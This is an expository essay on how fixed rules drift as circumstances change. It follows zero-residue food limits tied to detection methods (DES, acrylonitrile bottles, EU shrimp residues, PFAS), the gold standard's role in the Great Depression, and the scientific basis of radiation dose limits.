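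In *Hess & Clark v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974), the D.C. Circuit overturned the order on implants because the FDA had given manufacturers no chance to answer the new results. The judges added that the Delaney clause could not support the order either, because the mouse test, the only approved method for detecting residues, had never found any.

For DES, the legal meaning of zero stayed fixed at the sensitivity of a 1963 test, and the FDA could tighten it only by revoking the test's approval. The agency proposed to do so in March 1974 and finished in June 1979, with *Diethylstilbestrol; Withdrawal of Approval of New Animal Drug Applications* (1979). In 1975, while the proposal was pending, slaughterhouses reported more than 25 million treated cattle and 7 million treated sheep. Once there was no approved test, no company could qualify for the exception to the Delaney clause, so the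 clause applied to DES automatically.

Better chemical tests started the case against DES, but evidence of harm also supported it. A U.S. Senate hearing in the early 1970s was told that doctors had linked large doses in pregnancy to vaginal cancer in the patients' daughters. One study reported tumours in mice at 6.25 parts per billion in the diet, close to the amounts that the official mouse test for DES could miss. From that study, FDA scientists calculated that a cancer risk of one in a million corresponded to no more than 1 part per trillion, a two-thousandth of the smallest amount the official test could detect.

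Donald Kennedy, the FDA's commissioner, declined to rely on that calculation because cattle convert DES into other chemicals that nobody had tested for cancer, and the true safe level might be even lower. He concluded that nobody had shown any level to be safe, and that the use of DES in livestock was contributing to a "significant (though unquantifiable)" number of American cancers. This conclusion differed sharply from the agency's position in 1973, and it is hard to check, because Kennedy also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever link a particular cancer to DES residues in meat. An appeals court upheld the ban in 1980. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the judges accepted that the FDA's inability to determine a safe level was enough to require the manufacturers to prove safety.

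### Choosing the test to fit the risk

Before 1977 the FDA generally asked for the best test available when a company applied, so the strictness of "no residue" depended on the year of the application. It then tried to replace this practice with a general rule, which became known as "sensitivity of method" and works backward from the risk:

1. The FDA uses animal studies to estimate the concentration in the diet that carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.
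2. It adjusts that figure for how much meat, milk and eggs people consume, which gives a level for each food.
3. The company must supply a practical test that can measure residues at that level.
4. The drug's label must specify a waiting period before slaughter, long enough for the test to find nothing.

Instruments must now be sensitive enough to keep risk to a tolerated level, whereas under the older practice the risk consumers bore depended on how sensitive the available instrument was.

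The first version of the rule, in 1977, would have required companies to use any new practical test more sensitive than the rule demanded, so limits could still have tightened as detection improved. Merrill points out that this would have brought back the uncertainty the rule was supposed to end. A court struck down the 1977 version on procedural grounds, and the FDA dropped the requirement without explanation when it proposed the rule again in 1979.

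In a 1995 opinion, the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel advised that the FDA could reject a test for being too insensitive and did not have to adopt the most sensitive one. But if an approved test did find a residue, the statute did not let the FDA call the result "no residue", even if the amount was below the agency's own safe level. Companies therefore had good reason to submit tests that were just sensitive enough to be approved. The FDA later proposed a new definition of "no residue", and its *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* now includes the approved test's detection limit in the calculation.

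None of this required Congress to amend the proviso, because the proviso let the FDA choose the test. Congress never gave the agency that choice for food dyes.

### A bottle that had to leak

With packaging, the FDA went further and regulated a residue that nobody had detected. Companies made unbreakable drink bottles from an acrylonitrile plastic. A little unreacted acrylonitrile stays in the bottle wall and can seep into the drink. In 1975 the FDA accepted up to 300 parts per billion in the drink. Two years later, after acrylonitrile had harmed laboratory animals, the agency announced a limit of 50 parts per billion for other food containers and moved to ban the bottles, assuming none could meet that limit.

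The manufacturers responded with a bottle whose wall contained about 3.3 parts per million of unreacted acrylonitrile, where the FDA had previously allowed 80. A test that could detect 10 parts per billion found none in the drink. The FDA still banned the bottle, because it had measured leakage from older bottles and projected a smaller amount from the new one. At one point the agency also seemed to rely on the principle that any two substances in contact will diffuse into each other to some extent.

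Under that second argument, every material that touches food is a food additive, and a zero limit no longer depends on what laboratories can detect. Merrill cites an estimate that as many as 10,000 substances come close enough to food for small amounts to migrate into it. He thought the Delaney clause might eventually apply to conveyor belts and water pipes made from vinyl chloride, another carcinogen. The banned bottles released less than 10 parts per billion of acrylonitrile into a drink. Diet drinks contained about 400 parts per million of saccharin, which Congress had just kept on the market, or some 40,000 times as much. The two chemicals may not be equally potent, but Merrill expected packaging to pose considerably less risk than most direct additives.

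The detection limit then fell a hundredfold while the case was in court. After the D.C. Circuit asked for new measurements, Monsanto, one of the manufacturers, conceded that its bottle leaked acrylonitrile. But its expert reported that when the bottle wall contains less than about 0.1 parts per million of acrylonitrile, the plastic holds it so firmly that none escapes. The FDA had dismissed this idea as "speculative" when nobody could test it.

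In *Monsanto Company v. Donald Kennedy* (1979), the court sent part of the decision back to the FDA, ruling that the diffusion principle alone was not enough to classify a substance as an additive. The agency had to find "with a fair degree of confidence" that more than an insignificant amount enters the food, and it could ignore an amount too small to raise any health concern. It did not have to wait for direct detection, because it could rely on a sound projection from reliable data. Detection was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a substance to count as an additive.

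This is consistent with the same court's later ruling on dyes. The bottle case was about the earlier question of whether a trace counts as a food additive at all, which did not arise for Orange No. 17 because it was plainly a colour additive.

### Shrimp imports and the EU's reference points

The European Union had the same problem with imported food. In the 1990s it banned the antibiotic chloramphenicol in food animals because the drug can cause a rare and often fatal failure of the bone marrow, and regulators could not identify a safe dose. It also banned the nitrofurans, another group of antibacterial drugs. Neither had a permitted level, so any confirmed trace made a shipment illegal. From 2001, European laboratories found these drugs in shrimp from several Asian countries, and in January 2002 the EU suspended imports of many animal products from China.

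National laboratories had different instruments, so a shipment might fail in one port and pass in another. In 2003 the EU required official testing methods to detect chloramphenicol at 0.3 parts per billion and nitrofuran breakdown products at 1 part per billion. In 2005 it made those figures "reference points for action" on imports. Officials reject food at or above the reference point. They let food below it through, but investigate if the same drug keeps turning up.

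The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* (2019) replaced the 2005 decision and halved both numbers, to 0.15 and 0.5 parts per billion. The Commission sets them at the lowest level that official laboratories can achieve and reviews them as methods improve. European limits therefore still depend on what laboratories can detect, but they now change in published steps that exporters can prepare for, rather than whenever one laboratory gets a new machine.

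Traces also matter to the EU whether or not they are toxic, because farmers may not use these drugs at all, so a residue is evidence that someone broke the law. That evidence is weaker once laboratories can detect traces that did not come from the drugs. Laboratories test for one of the nitrofurans by looking for semicarbazide, which also occurs naturally in crayfish, so under the 2019 regulation semicarbazide alone is not proof that a crayfish farmer used the drug.

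### Limits that follow the laboratory on purpose

Regulators sometimes deliberately tie a limit to the best available measurement method. PFOA and PFOS are long-lasting industrial chemicals found in water supplies. In 2024 the EPA set a non-enforceable health goal of zero for each in drinking water and an enforceable limit of 4.0 parts per trillion. American law requires the agency to set the enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible, and 4.0 is about the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country can reliably quantify. The EPA chose that level because it could enforce it, and does not claim that 3 parts per trillion is safe.

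The limits were still in place in 2026, but in May the EPA proposed letting water systems apply for two more years to comply, until April 26, 2031 (*Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels*, 2026). A companion proposal would withdraw the limits on several related chemicals. The agency intended to finalise both within the year, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2026), but on September 18 the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* still listed them as proposals. The EPA has estimated that 6 to 10 per cent of the 66,000 water systems under the rule may have to act, according to Water Finance & Management's *EPA extends PFAS compliance deadline in new proposals*.

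The water limit is a good example of a rule that uses measurement to force progress. Utilities know the number they must reach, and a better instrument does not make their water illegal until the EPA sets a new limit. The DES case supports better detection for a different reason, because it shows that a new test can expose a danger an older one had missed. The residues were near a dose that had reportedly given mice tumours, and regulators would have missed them if they had kept relying on the mouse test.

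The bottle case fits only in part. Pressure from regulators led to cleaner plastic, and Merrill describes makers of vinyl chloride packaging who learned to remove leftover vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, under vacuum until no test could detect it. But the FDA had banned acrylonitrile bottles regardless of how much acrylonitrile remained in their walls, so a company that cut the residue from 3.3 parts per million to 0.1 would still have faced the ban. The judges suggested that the FDA announce an acceptable level, which would give manufacturers a target.

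Protection against poisoning is the weakest justification for the EU's limits on drug residues in shrimp, because the Commission bases its reference points on what laboratories can measure rather than on a dose known to cause harm. The limits are easier to defend as a way to catch farmers who use banned drugs, provided the residue could not have come from another source.

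## The gold standard in the Great Depression

Zero-tolerance limits became stricter as laboratory instruments improved, even though no one amended them. The gold standard tightened in a similar way after 1928, when a few central banks took in gold that others needed to meet their legal requirements.

A country on the gold standard promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price and let people move gold freely across its borders. Any two currencies on the standard therefore had a fixed exchange rate. The promise was meant to keep governments from printing money to pay their bills, which makes it a remedy for time inconsistency. In the 1920s most countries added a legal reserve requirement, or cover ratio, which obliged the central bank to hold gold worth a stated share of the money it issued. *The French Gold Sink and the Great Deflation of 1929–32* (Irwin, 2012) lists the main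 ones. The United States required 40 per cent cover for its notes, France required 35 per cent for notes and deposits, and Britain required full cover for every note beyond the first £280 million.

### The arithmetic of gold cover

Suppose a central bank must hold gold worth 40 per cent of its notes, and it has issued $100 in notes against $40 in gold. A customer exchanges a $1 note for gold. The bank's remaining $39 of gold can back only $97.50 of notes, but $99 of notes are still in circulation. It has to withdraw another $1.50 by calling in loans or selling bonds, so losing $1 of gold removes $2.50 of notes from circulation.

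A bank with spare gold could absorb the loss, but spare gold was scarce. *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (Bernanke and James, 1990) reports that 41 countries together held about $9.4 billion of gold in 1929, and that reserve requirements tied up all but $2.2 billion of it.

When there is less money to spend, prices tend to fall, and falling prices make debt more expensive. Someone who borrows $100 for a year at 2 per cent owes $102. If prices fall by 10 per cent over that year, $102 buys as much as $113 did when she took out the loan, so in real terms she pays about 13 per cent interest. The central bank can do little about this by cutting interest rates, because nobody will lend at less than zero when cash keeps its face value. In countries on gold, wholesale prices fell faster than in this example, by about 13 per cent in 1930 and about as much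 again in 1931.

### Why the promise was easier to keep before 1914

The gold standard ran for more than thirty years before the First World War without a major crisis. Drawing on the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, Bernanke (1994), in *The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression*, attributes this to investors' belief that central banks would defend their currencies and help one another do so. If a currency slipped below its official value, investors bought it because they expected it to recover. Their buying pushed it back up, so central banks had to do little to defend it.

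Governments suspended the gold standard when the war began. Britain returned to it in 1925 and France by 1928, and by 1929 nearly every market economy was back on gold. But investors had less reason than before the war to trust governments to stay on it. Many more people could vote and the labour movement was stronger, so a government that put people out of work by raising interest rates to protect its currency might lose office. Investors who doubted a government's resolve sold its currency at the first sign of trouble, which made the currency harder to defend.

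War debts added to the strain. Americans lent money to Germany, Germany paid reparations to Britain and France, and those two repaid their war loans from the United States. When the Federal Reserve tightened credit in 1928, partly to slow speculation in shares, American lending to Germany largely stopped, and Germany's gold reserves soon shrank.

Gold was also very unevenly distributed. The law set a minimum cover ratio but no maximum, so a country that lost gold eventually had to shrink its money supply, while a country that gained gold did not have to expand it. France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 7 per cent in 1926 to 27 per cent in 1932, by Irwin's figures, and the Bank of France's cover ratio rose from about 40 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. World reserves grew by 24 per cent between the end of 1927 and the end of 1932, and France took in almost all of the increase.

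This was partly the result of another precommitment. After high inflation in the mid-1920s, France passed a law in 1928 that barred its central bank from buying and selling government bonds on the open market, so that it could never again print money to cover a deficit. But buying bonds was also the most direct way to turn the incoming gold into new francs, so the law added to deflation in the rest of the world.

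Bernanke uses an identity to show how the world's money could shrink while its gold grew. In slightly simplified notation,

$$M=\frac{M}{B}\times\frac{B}{R}\times\frac{R}{PQ}\times P\times Q.$$

Here *M* is cash plus bank deposits, *B* is cash plus the reserves of commercial banks, *R* is the central bank's gold and foreign currency, *P* is the official price of gold and *Q* is the quantity of gold it holds. Worldwide, *Q* was rising and *P* was fixed, so the fall in *M* must have come from the three ratios. These fell as depositors and central banks tried to protect themselves from a shortage, and together they caused it. Depositors who feared for their banks took out cash, which lowered *M*/*B*. Central banks that feared a run on their currencies held more reserves against each note, which lowered *B*/*R*, and swapped foreign currency for gold, which lowered *R*/*PQ*.

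### Why governments held on

In lectures in New York in 1928, the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel warned that if central banks competed for gold, prices would fall, the world would enter a long depression, and countries might respond by abolishing the gold standard.

The gold standard rested on two beliefs. One was that governments free to print money would cause inflation, which the hyperinflations of the early 1920s in Germany, Austria, Hungary and Poland strongly supported. The other was that a currency with a steady gold price would also keep a steady value in goods. The price of gold was a proxy for the value of money, and by the end of 1930 the proxy had plainly failed. An ounce of gold still cost the same number of dollars or francs, but the prices of goods in general had fallen by more than a tenth within a year. Measured from the end of 1930, Britain's revision lag was about nine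 months and France's was nearly six years.

Eichengreen and Temin (2000), in *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression*, attribute the delay to a "mentality of the gold standard" that political leaders and central bankers shared and reinforced when they talked to one another. They argue that mass politics defeated this mentality only after the world was in depression.

Memories of inflation made this mentality strongest in France. The franc had gone through a series of crises between 1922 and 1926, and Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, say that neither the French public nor French officials would consider devaluation before 1936. Bernanke adds that many French people saw the gold franc as a matter of national pride, and that even the Communists believed in sound money and austerity. Staying on gold also preserved a bargain that French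 interest groups had reached when the inflation ended. Creditors in any country had another reason to oppose devaluation, because falling prices meant the money they were repaid bought more, as long as their borrowers stayed solvent.

In Germany, the Nazis campaigned to leave the gold standard. *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* quotes the historian Knut Borchardt, who found that Germans at the time saw staying on it as "a kind of bulwark against Hitler".

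Some also argued that a government should never devalue. Devaluing once, even for good reasons, would show that its promise depended on circumstances. Lenders would then expect it to devalue again, and would charge more interest or take their money elsewhere. If this is right, hardship is no reason to leave gold, because lenders will trust the promise only if the government keeps it even then.

The rule was less strict before 1914. Countries suspended gold payments during wars and returned to the old price as soon as they could. The economists Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland count these suspensions as part of the rule's normal operation, and think that a reputation for returning to gold made it easier for governments to borrow. The old gold standard therefore had an escape clause for wars, provided the government returned at the same price, but there was no agreed clause for depressions.

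### What happened in the countries that left

The Kreditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, failed in May 1931. The panic spread to Germany, which restricted foreign exchange dealings in July, and then to Britain, which left the gold standard in September. Denmark, Sweden, Canada, New Zealand and British India left the same month, and Japan left in December. The United States followed in April 1933, a month after Franklin Roosevelt became president. A group of countries around France, known as the gold bloc, stayed on gold longest. Belgium left in March 1935. France, Switzerland and the Netherlands left in September 1936, and Poland left a month later.

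Eichengreen and Sachs compared ten western European countries. For each, they plotted industrial production in 1935 against the share of its 1929 gold value that the currency still had. The line that best fits the ten points is

$$\text{production in 1935}=153.9-0.69\times\text{gold value of the currency in 1935},$$

with both quantities set at 100 in 1929. France had not devalued, so its currency stood at 100 and the line puts its production at 85. The pound stood at 59, for which the line gives 113. The exchange rate accounts for a little over half of the variation among the ten countries, which is a lot for a single factor, though ten points is a small sample.

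The pattern also held in larger samples. In Bernanke and James's data for 24 countries, industrial production between 1932 and 1935 grew about seven percentage points a year faster in countries off gold. Bernanke later extended the comparison to as many as 26 countries. Over the same four years, the yearly gaps in favour of countries off gold added up to about 36 per cent in manufacturing output and 35 per cent in employment. He reports that no country recovered significantly while it stayed on gold.

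Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke suspected that leaving gold worked by changing people's expectations about prices. Nobody ran systematic surveys of expectations in the 1930s, so for *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* they built a statistical model for each country to forecast inflation a year ahead, using only figures available at the time. As a check, they compared the forecasts with cotton futures prices. The two moved together closely in the United States, Britain and France, and less closely in Germany and Japan.

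In August 1931 the model forecast that British wholesale prices would fall by 10.7 per cent over the year to September 1932. Britain left the gold standard the following month, and prices rose by 2.1 per cent over that year.

The table shows how much the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) changed from its average in the three months before each country left the gold standard.

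| Country | Left gold | Change in the month of exit (percentage points) | Change after one year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1931 | +0.9 | −8.5 |
| Denmark | September 1931 | +4.4 | −7.3 |
| New Zealand | September 1931 | +3.0 | −6.9 |
| Sweden | September 1931 | +3.8 | −7.1 |
| Finland | October 1931 | +2.6 | −8.6 |
| Japan | December 1931 | −0.1 | −17.2 |
| Peru | May 1932 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
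| South Africa | December 1932 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| United States | April 1933 | +3.7 | −21.0 |
| Estonia | June 1933 | +0.8 | −9.5 |
| Belgium | March 1935 | −0.4 | −11.9 |

Real rates often rose at first, partly because several central banks had just raised interest rates in a last attempt to defend their currencies. A year later, real rates were lower in every country, by an average of 8.4 percentage points outside the United States. Higher expected inflation accounts for 7.8 of those points, and lower nominal interest rates account for the rest.

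Real rates might have fallen in 1932 anyway, so the paper also compares seven countries that left gold between September and December 1931 with ten that were still on it in March 1933. In the six months before September 1931, real rates averaged 16.8 per cent in the countries that left and 13.1 per cent in those that stayed. In the six months after December, they averaged 10.2 and 14.4 per cent. Rates therefore fell by 6.6 points in the first group and rose by 1.3 in the second, which gives a difference-in-differences estimate of a 7.9-point fall from leaving gold. With twelve-month averages, the estimate is 9.0 points.

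One weakness of this comparison is that the early leavers started with higher rates, which may have had further to fall. The paper therefore uses synthetic matching, which compares an early leaver with a weighted blend of countries that stayed. Denmark's blend is 85 per cent Netherlands, 12 per cent Dutch East Indies and 3 per cent Italy, because that mixture closely tracked Danish real rates before September 1931. Afterwards the Danish rate fell, while the blend's stayed high for at least a year. Results were similar for Finland, New Zealand, Sweden and Britain. For the other early leavers, no blend matched well enough.

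### Whether gold was really the cause

Governments did not choose at random when to leave the gold standard. If countries that were about to recover anyway tended to leave early, all of these comparisons would overstate the benefit of leaving. Bernanke thinks any bias is more likely to understate the benefit, because one would expect the weakest economies to leave first, yet the countries that left first recovered soonest. He also notes that average economic conditions in 1929 and 1930 were about the same in countries that left in 1931 and countries that did not.

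Eichengreen and Sachs think that countries' experience in the 1920s largely determined which of them left the gold standard. Countries that had been through serious inflation clung to gold, while Britain, which had worked its way back to its pre-war gold price, hardly discussed returning once it had left.

*The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* tests this idea in eleven European countries. It uses what happened to inflation and output when each country returned to gold in the 1920s to predict how far that country would devalue between 1930 and 1935. The predicted part of the devaluation went with lower real interest rates, and a 30 per cent devaluation lowered the real rate by about six percentage points. This technique, called instrumental variables, works only if the experience of the 1920s affected real rates in the 1930s only through devaluation. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold,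 and I think the doubt is serious. A government with no recent memory of inflation might also have been more willing to spend or to rescue banks, and the method would attribute the effects of those policies to devaluation.

Some countries could have expanded their money supply without leaving the gold standard. The United States and France held more than 60 per cent of the world's monetary gold in 1932, and the Bank of France had over twice the gold cover the law required. Irwin estimates that the gold these two countries held beyond their 1928 cover ratios directly explains about 40 per cent of the worldwide deflation, and that the United States held roughly three-fifths of this excess and France the rest. Bernanke and James call the first contractions in both countries "largely self-inflicted wounds". The economist David Glasner, on his blog Uneasy Money, blames policymakers for choices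 the rules did not require, but he also calls the gold standard "the mechanism that transformed stupidity into catastrophe".

Peter Temin doubted that even the Federal Reserve had much freedom once the downturn began, because any central bank that expanded alone would lose gold. Whoever is right about the Federal Reserve, the objection shifts some of the blame from the fixed price of gold to the one-sided reserve requirements and the people who worked within them. It applies much less to a country like Britain, which was struggling to keep its gold.

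Bank failures are a competing explanation for the severity of the Depression. Bernanke and James found that countries with severe banking panics had much worse depressions, as did countries that stayed on gold. The two causes are hard to separate because a central bank should lend freely in a panic, but one defending a gold price has to tighten credit. Almost no country had a serious panic after it left gold, although by then most had also reformed their banks. No Canadian bank failed during the Depression, yet Canada's industrial production kept falling for a year after it left gold. Sound banks were therefore not enough to protect a country, and leaving gold did not always bring a quick recovery.

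Other explanations start outside the monetary system, with the sharp drop in American consumer spending in 1930 or the surplus farms and factories left by the First World War. These may help explain how the slump started, but they are less help in explaining why countries that left gold recovered sooner than countries that stayed. Karau (2020), in *Buried in the Vaults of Central Banks*, notes that researchers using formal statistical models of the economy have been more sceptical of monetary causes than historians have. Eichengreen (2002), in *Still Fettered After All These Years*, describes a near-consensus that combines policy mistakes and banking crises with the gold standard, which spread the damage from one country to another.

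Economists also disagree about how falling prices did their harm. Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke find that people expected deflation, which made new borrowing expensive. Bernanke and James doubt that people foresaw all of it. Safe assets paid similar interest in countries on and off gold, so investors who correctly predicted prices in 1932 would have accepted real returns 11 or 12 points lower in one group than in the other. If the deflation was a surprise, most of the damage came through existing debts, which became harder to repay than borrowers had expected and so hurt banks too. In both accounts, the remedy was to stop prices from falling.

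The evidence on the effects of leaving gold is stronger for prices and interest rates than for output. Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke had suitable monthly output figures for only seven countries, and Britain's recovery was slow to start. The American Economic Association's *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024), a summary of their work, acknowledges that the effect on output is unclear from these figures. The case that leaving gold revived production rests mainly on the older comparisons of yearly data.

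Those comparisons also overstate the world's overall gain from devaluation. A country that devalued made its exports cheaper and took some business from its neighbours, and Eichengreen and Sachs conclude that the devaluations hurt other countries on balance. Part of the gap between the two groups is therefore harm that countries leaving gold did to those that stayed. In Eichengreen and Sachs's model, every country would have gained if all had devalued together and issued more money against their revalued gold.

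### Whether leaving destroyed credibility

Gold flowed into the countries that broke their promise and devalued, though it should have drained out if the argument for never bending was right. On the line that Eichengreen and Sachs fitted to their data, a country whose currency had lost 40 per cent of its gold value held about a third more gold in 1935 than in 1929, while a country that had not devalued held 40 per cent less. Bernanke attributes this to speculators having more confidence in a currency that had already fallen than in one that was clearly overvalued.

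Britain also paid less than France on its treasury bills from 1933 to 1935, even though Britain had broken its promise to stay on gold and France was still on it. France's rate rose from 2.06 per cent in 1933 to 3.38 per cent by 1935. Inflation did not get out of hand either. Prices in most countries off gold had steadied by 1933 and rose only mildly over the next three years.

Some of the fears were justified. Exchange rates became more variable and harder to predict, according to *Relaxing the External Constraint*, a study of Europe in the 1930s. Each devaluation also made investors look for the next country that might devalue, and central banks responded by hoarding more gold. Much of the distrust fell on countries that had not yet devalued. Those countries kept their gold price partly by restricting trade. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*,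 found that they relied more on tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls than countries that had left the gold standard.

The defenders of gold were also right that leaving the gold standard would make people expect higher inflation. But in 1931 people expected steep deflation, and recovery depended on changing that expectation. *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* points out that returning to gold had helped end the hyperinflations of the 1920s in the same way, by convincing people that the old policy was over.

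Partial breaks with gold did less to change expectations. Germany and Hungary restricted foreign exchange dealings in 1931 but kept their official gold prices, and such controls had no consistent effect on expected inflation. Bernanke counts such countries as having left gold, while Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke do not. Many central banks stayed cautious even in countries that openly left gold in 1931. The money supply in Britain and the countries that followed it hardly changed in 1932, which may be why expectations there were slow to shift.

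Breaking a promise about inflation is easier in a slump. Lenders might have been less forgiving of a government that left gold during a boom, but there is no example of this from the 1930s. Leaving gold also did not always mean giving up a fixed price permanently. The United States set a new gold price for the dollar in January 1934, nine months after it left.

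## Radiation dose limits and the duty to go below them

Critics have called the scientific basis of radiation protection outdated for decades, but it is disputed rather than refuted, so nobody can date its failure or measure a revision lag. With the gold standard, by contrast, it was plain by the end of 1930 that a steady gold price did not keep the value of money steady. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, to reconsider the scientific basis of its radiation rules. The agency replied in July 2026 that no better basis was available, and then proposed to delete a duty it had derived from the existing one.

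### A limit, a model and a duty

The gray measures the energy radiation deposits in the body, in joules per kilogram. The sievert adjusts that figure for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, so equal numbers mean roughly equal cancer risk. For X-rays and gamma rays, a gray to the whole body is about a sievert. American regulations use the rem, a hundredth of a sievert, so 1 millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem. Natural sources give the average American about 3 mSv a year.

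People arguing about radiation rules often confuse a limit, a model and a duty. The limits are plain rules that forbid a licensee to expose a worker to more than 50 mSv a year, or a member of the public to more than 1 mSv a year.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that added cancer risk is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. It is a claim about biology and does not by itself require any action.

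The duty is to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. A hospital whose staff receive 10 mSv a year is well within the limit, but under ALARA it must still consider whether it could reasonably reduce their doses to 5. ALARA is a standard, because "reasonably" leaves the answer to later judgment. It follows from the model because, if every dose carries some risk, there is a reason to reduce doses that are already legal.

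When the NRC last thoroughly rewrote its limits, in 1991, it said that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, or whether the risk is proportional to dose if they do. It adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as a matter of policy because it saw no convincing evidence of a dose below which radiation is safe. This premise was more modest than its critics often suggest. Convincing evidence of a safe dose would refute it, but evidence that the risk at low doses is uncertain does not, because the NRC acknowledged that uncertainty from the start.

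### What the model predicts

Radiation-protection bodies commonly put the added risk of fatal cancer at about 5 per cent per sievert. With the dose *D* in sieverts,

$$\text{added risk of fatal cancer}=0.05\times D.$$

| Exposure | Total dose | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| A single dose of 20 mSv | 20 mSv | 0.1% |
| The public limit, every year for 70 years | 70 mSv | 0.35% |
| Natural background, 3 mSv a year for 70 years | 210 mSv | About 1% |
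| The worker limit, every year for 40 years | 2,000 mSv | 10% |

For comparison, about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than blood cancers). The last row applies to almost nobody, because actual doses are usually far below the limit.

The same formula can be used to estimate deaths across a population. If a million people each receive 1 mSv, their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 50 deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations most countries follow, advised in 2007 against calculating deaths this way from trivial individual doses. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation gave similar advice in 2012.

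They object that the multiplication makes an uncertain estimate look like a count of deaths. Researchers measured the slope of the line mostly at doses of 100 mSv or more, and at 1 mSv the plausible range of effects includes zero. Multiplying by a million people does not make the estimate more certain. A collective dose also hides how much each person received. A thousand people who each receive one sievert also have a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts and 50 computed deaths, but each of them faces an added risk of 5 per cent. About 200 of the thousand would have died of solid cancers anyway, with a random variation of about 13 either way, so 50 more would be obvious. Among the million, about 200,000 would have died of solid cancers anyway, with a random variation of about 400, so no study could detect 50 more.

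If LNT is correct, the 50 deaths do occur, but nobody can identify them. The ICRP still uses collective dose to compare ways of doing the same job and find the one that exposes people least.

### The evidence at low doses

A short calculation shows why the dispute has lasted so long. Suppose researchers follow *n* exposed people until they die, and know exactly what share *p* would have died of cancer without the exposure. For the predicted excess to be twice the random error, they need

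$$n=\frac{4p(1-p)}{(0.05D)^2}.$$

With *p* at 20 per cent, detecting the effect of a dose requires a study of about 26,000 people at 100 mSv, 640,000 at 20 mSv and 256 million at 1 mSv. Cutting the dose to a tenth makes the necessary study a hundred times larger. Real studies do somewhat better by comparing people across a range of doses, but the effects of smoking, diet and errors in the dose records can easily be larger than the effect of the radiation.

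The main source of evidence is the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings since 1950. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from their location and shielding. Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analysed deaths among about 86,600 survivors through 2003 and found that a dose of 1 gray raised the rate of death from solid cancer by 42 per cent. In a model that allowed for a threshold, their best estimate of the threshold was zero. Grant and colleagues (2017) studied new cases of solid cancer in about 105,000 members of the cohort and found a statistically significant increase even when they looked only at doses below 100 milligray (mGy). But in men the dose-response curve bent upwards, which implies less risk per unit of dose at the low end than a straight line would.

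The atomic bomb survivors received their doses in an instant, while nuclear workers receive theirs over decades, which gives cells time to repair damage. The ICRP allows for this by halving the risk per unit of dose that it derives from the survivors, and its estimate of about 5 per cent per sievert already includes that correction.

INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, tests the correction directly. Richardson and colleagues (2023, BMJ) followed 309,932 workers who had worn radiation badges. Of these, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray (90 per cent confidence interval 27 to 77 per cent). By that estimate, a worker with a career total of 20 mGy has a rate about 1 per cent higher than an unexposed colleague. On a baseline risk of 20 per cent, this adds about 0.2 percentage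 points, twice what the standard figure predicts.

Restricting the analysis to workers with less than 100 mGy roughly doubled the slope but also widened the confidence interval. The study had no direct smoking records for most workers, so Richardson and colleagues checked indirectly by leaving out lung cancer and cancer of the lung's lining, which smoking and asbestos cause. The result changed only modestly. Another unmeasured difference between workers with high and low doses could still explain part of the trend, but the study does not support the idea that spreading a dose over many years makes it harmless.

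The evidence since then includes a study of medical scans by Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025) in the New England Journal of Medicine. It followed 3.7 million children in the United States and Ontario, 2,961 of whom developed blood cancers. Children whose bone marrow had received 50 to 100 mGy had about 3.6 times the risk of children with no exposure. At only 1 to 5 mGy, the risk was still 41 per cent higher. An increase that large at so small a dose may not be due to radiation alone, because some children may have been scanned for early symptoms of an undiagnosed cancer. The researchers excluded scans in the months just before diagnosis, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Children are also more sensitive to radiation than adults, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a reactor crew.

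### The case for a threshold

People who believe in a threshold start with biology. Cells constantly repair broken DNA, and badly damaged cells often destroy themselves. Small doses can even stimulate these defences. If the defences can deal with all the damage from a small dose, the risk is zero until the dose is large enough to overwhelm them. Extrapolating in a straight line from high doses to zero would then predict harm that doesn't occur.

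Some go further and argue for hormesis, the idea that small doses are good for people. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT on that ground. The petitioners proposed raising the worker limit to 100 mSv a year, giving the public the same limit, and ending the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific advisory body supported basing regulation on it.

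People who live with high natural radiation provide more direct evidence. Parts of the coast of Kerala, India, have thorium-rich sand, and some residents receive several times the usual background dose. Nair and colleagues (2009) followed nearly 70,000 residents for an average of ten years and found no increase in cancer with dose. They estimated that the risk of cancers other than leukaemia fell by 13 per cent per gray, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 58 per cent to a rise of 46 per cent. INWORKS's interval begins at a rise of 27 per cent, so the same modest risk could fit both studies, though the true risks could also differ.

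NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair were "totally effective" at low doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm. Cells can survive with badly repaired DNA, and the staff saw no reason to think that the body's later defences against tumours work differently when radiation caused the tumour.

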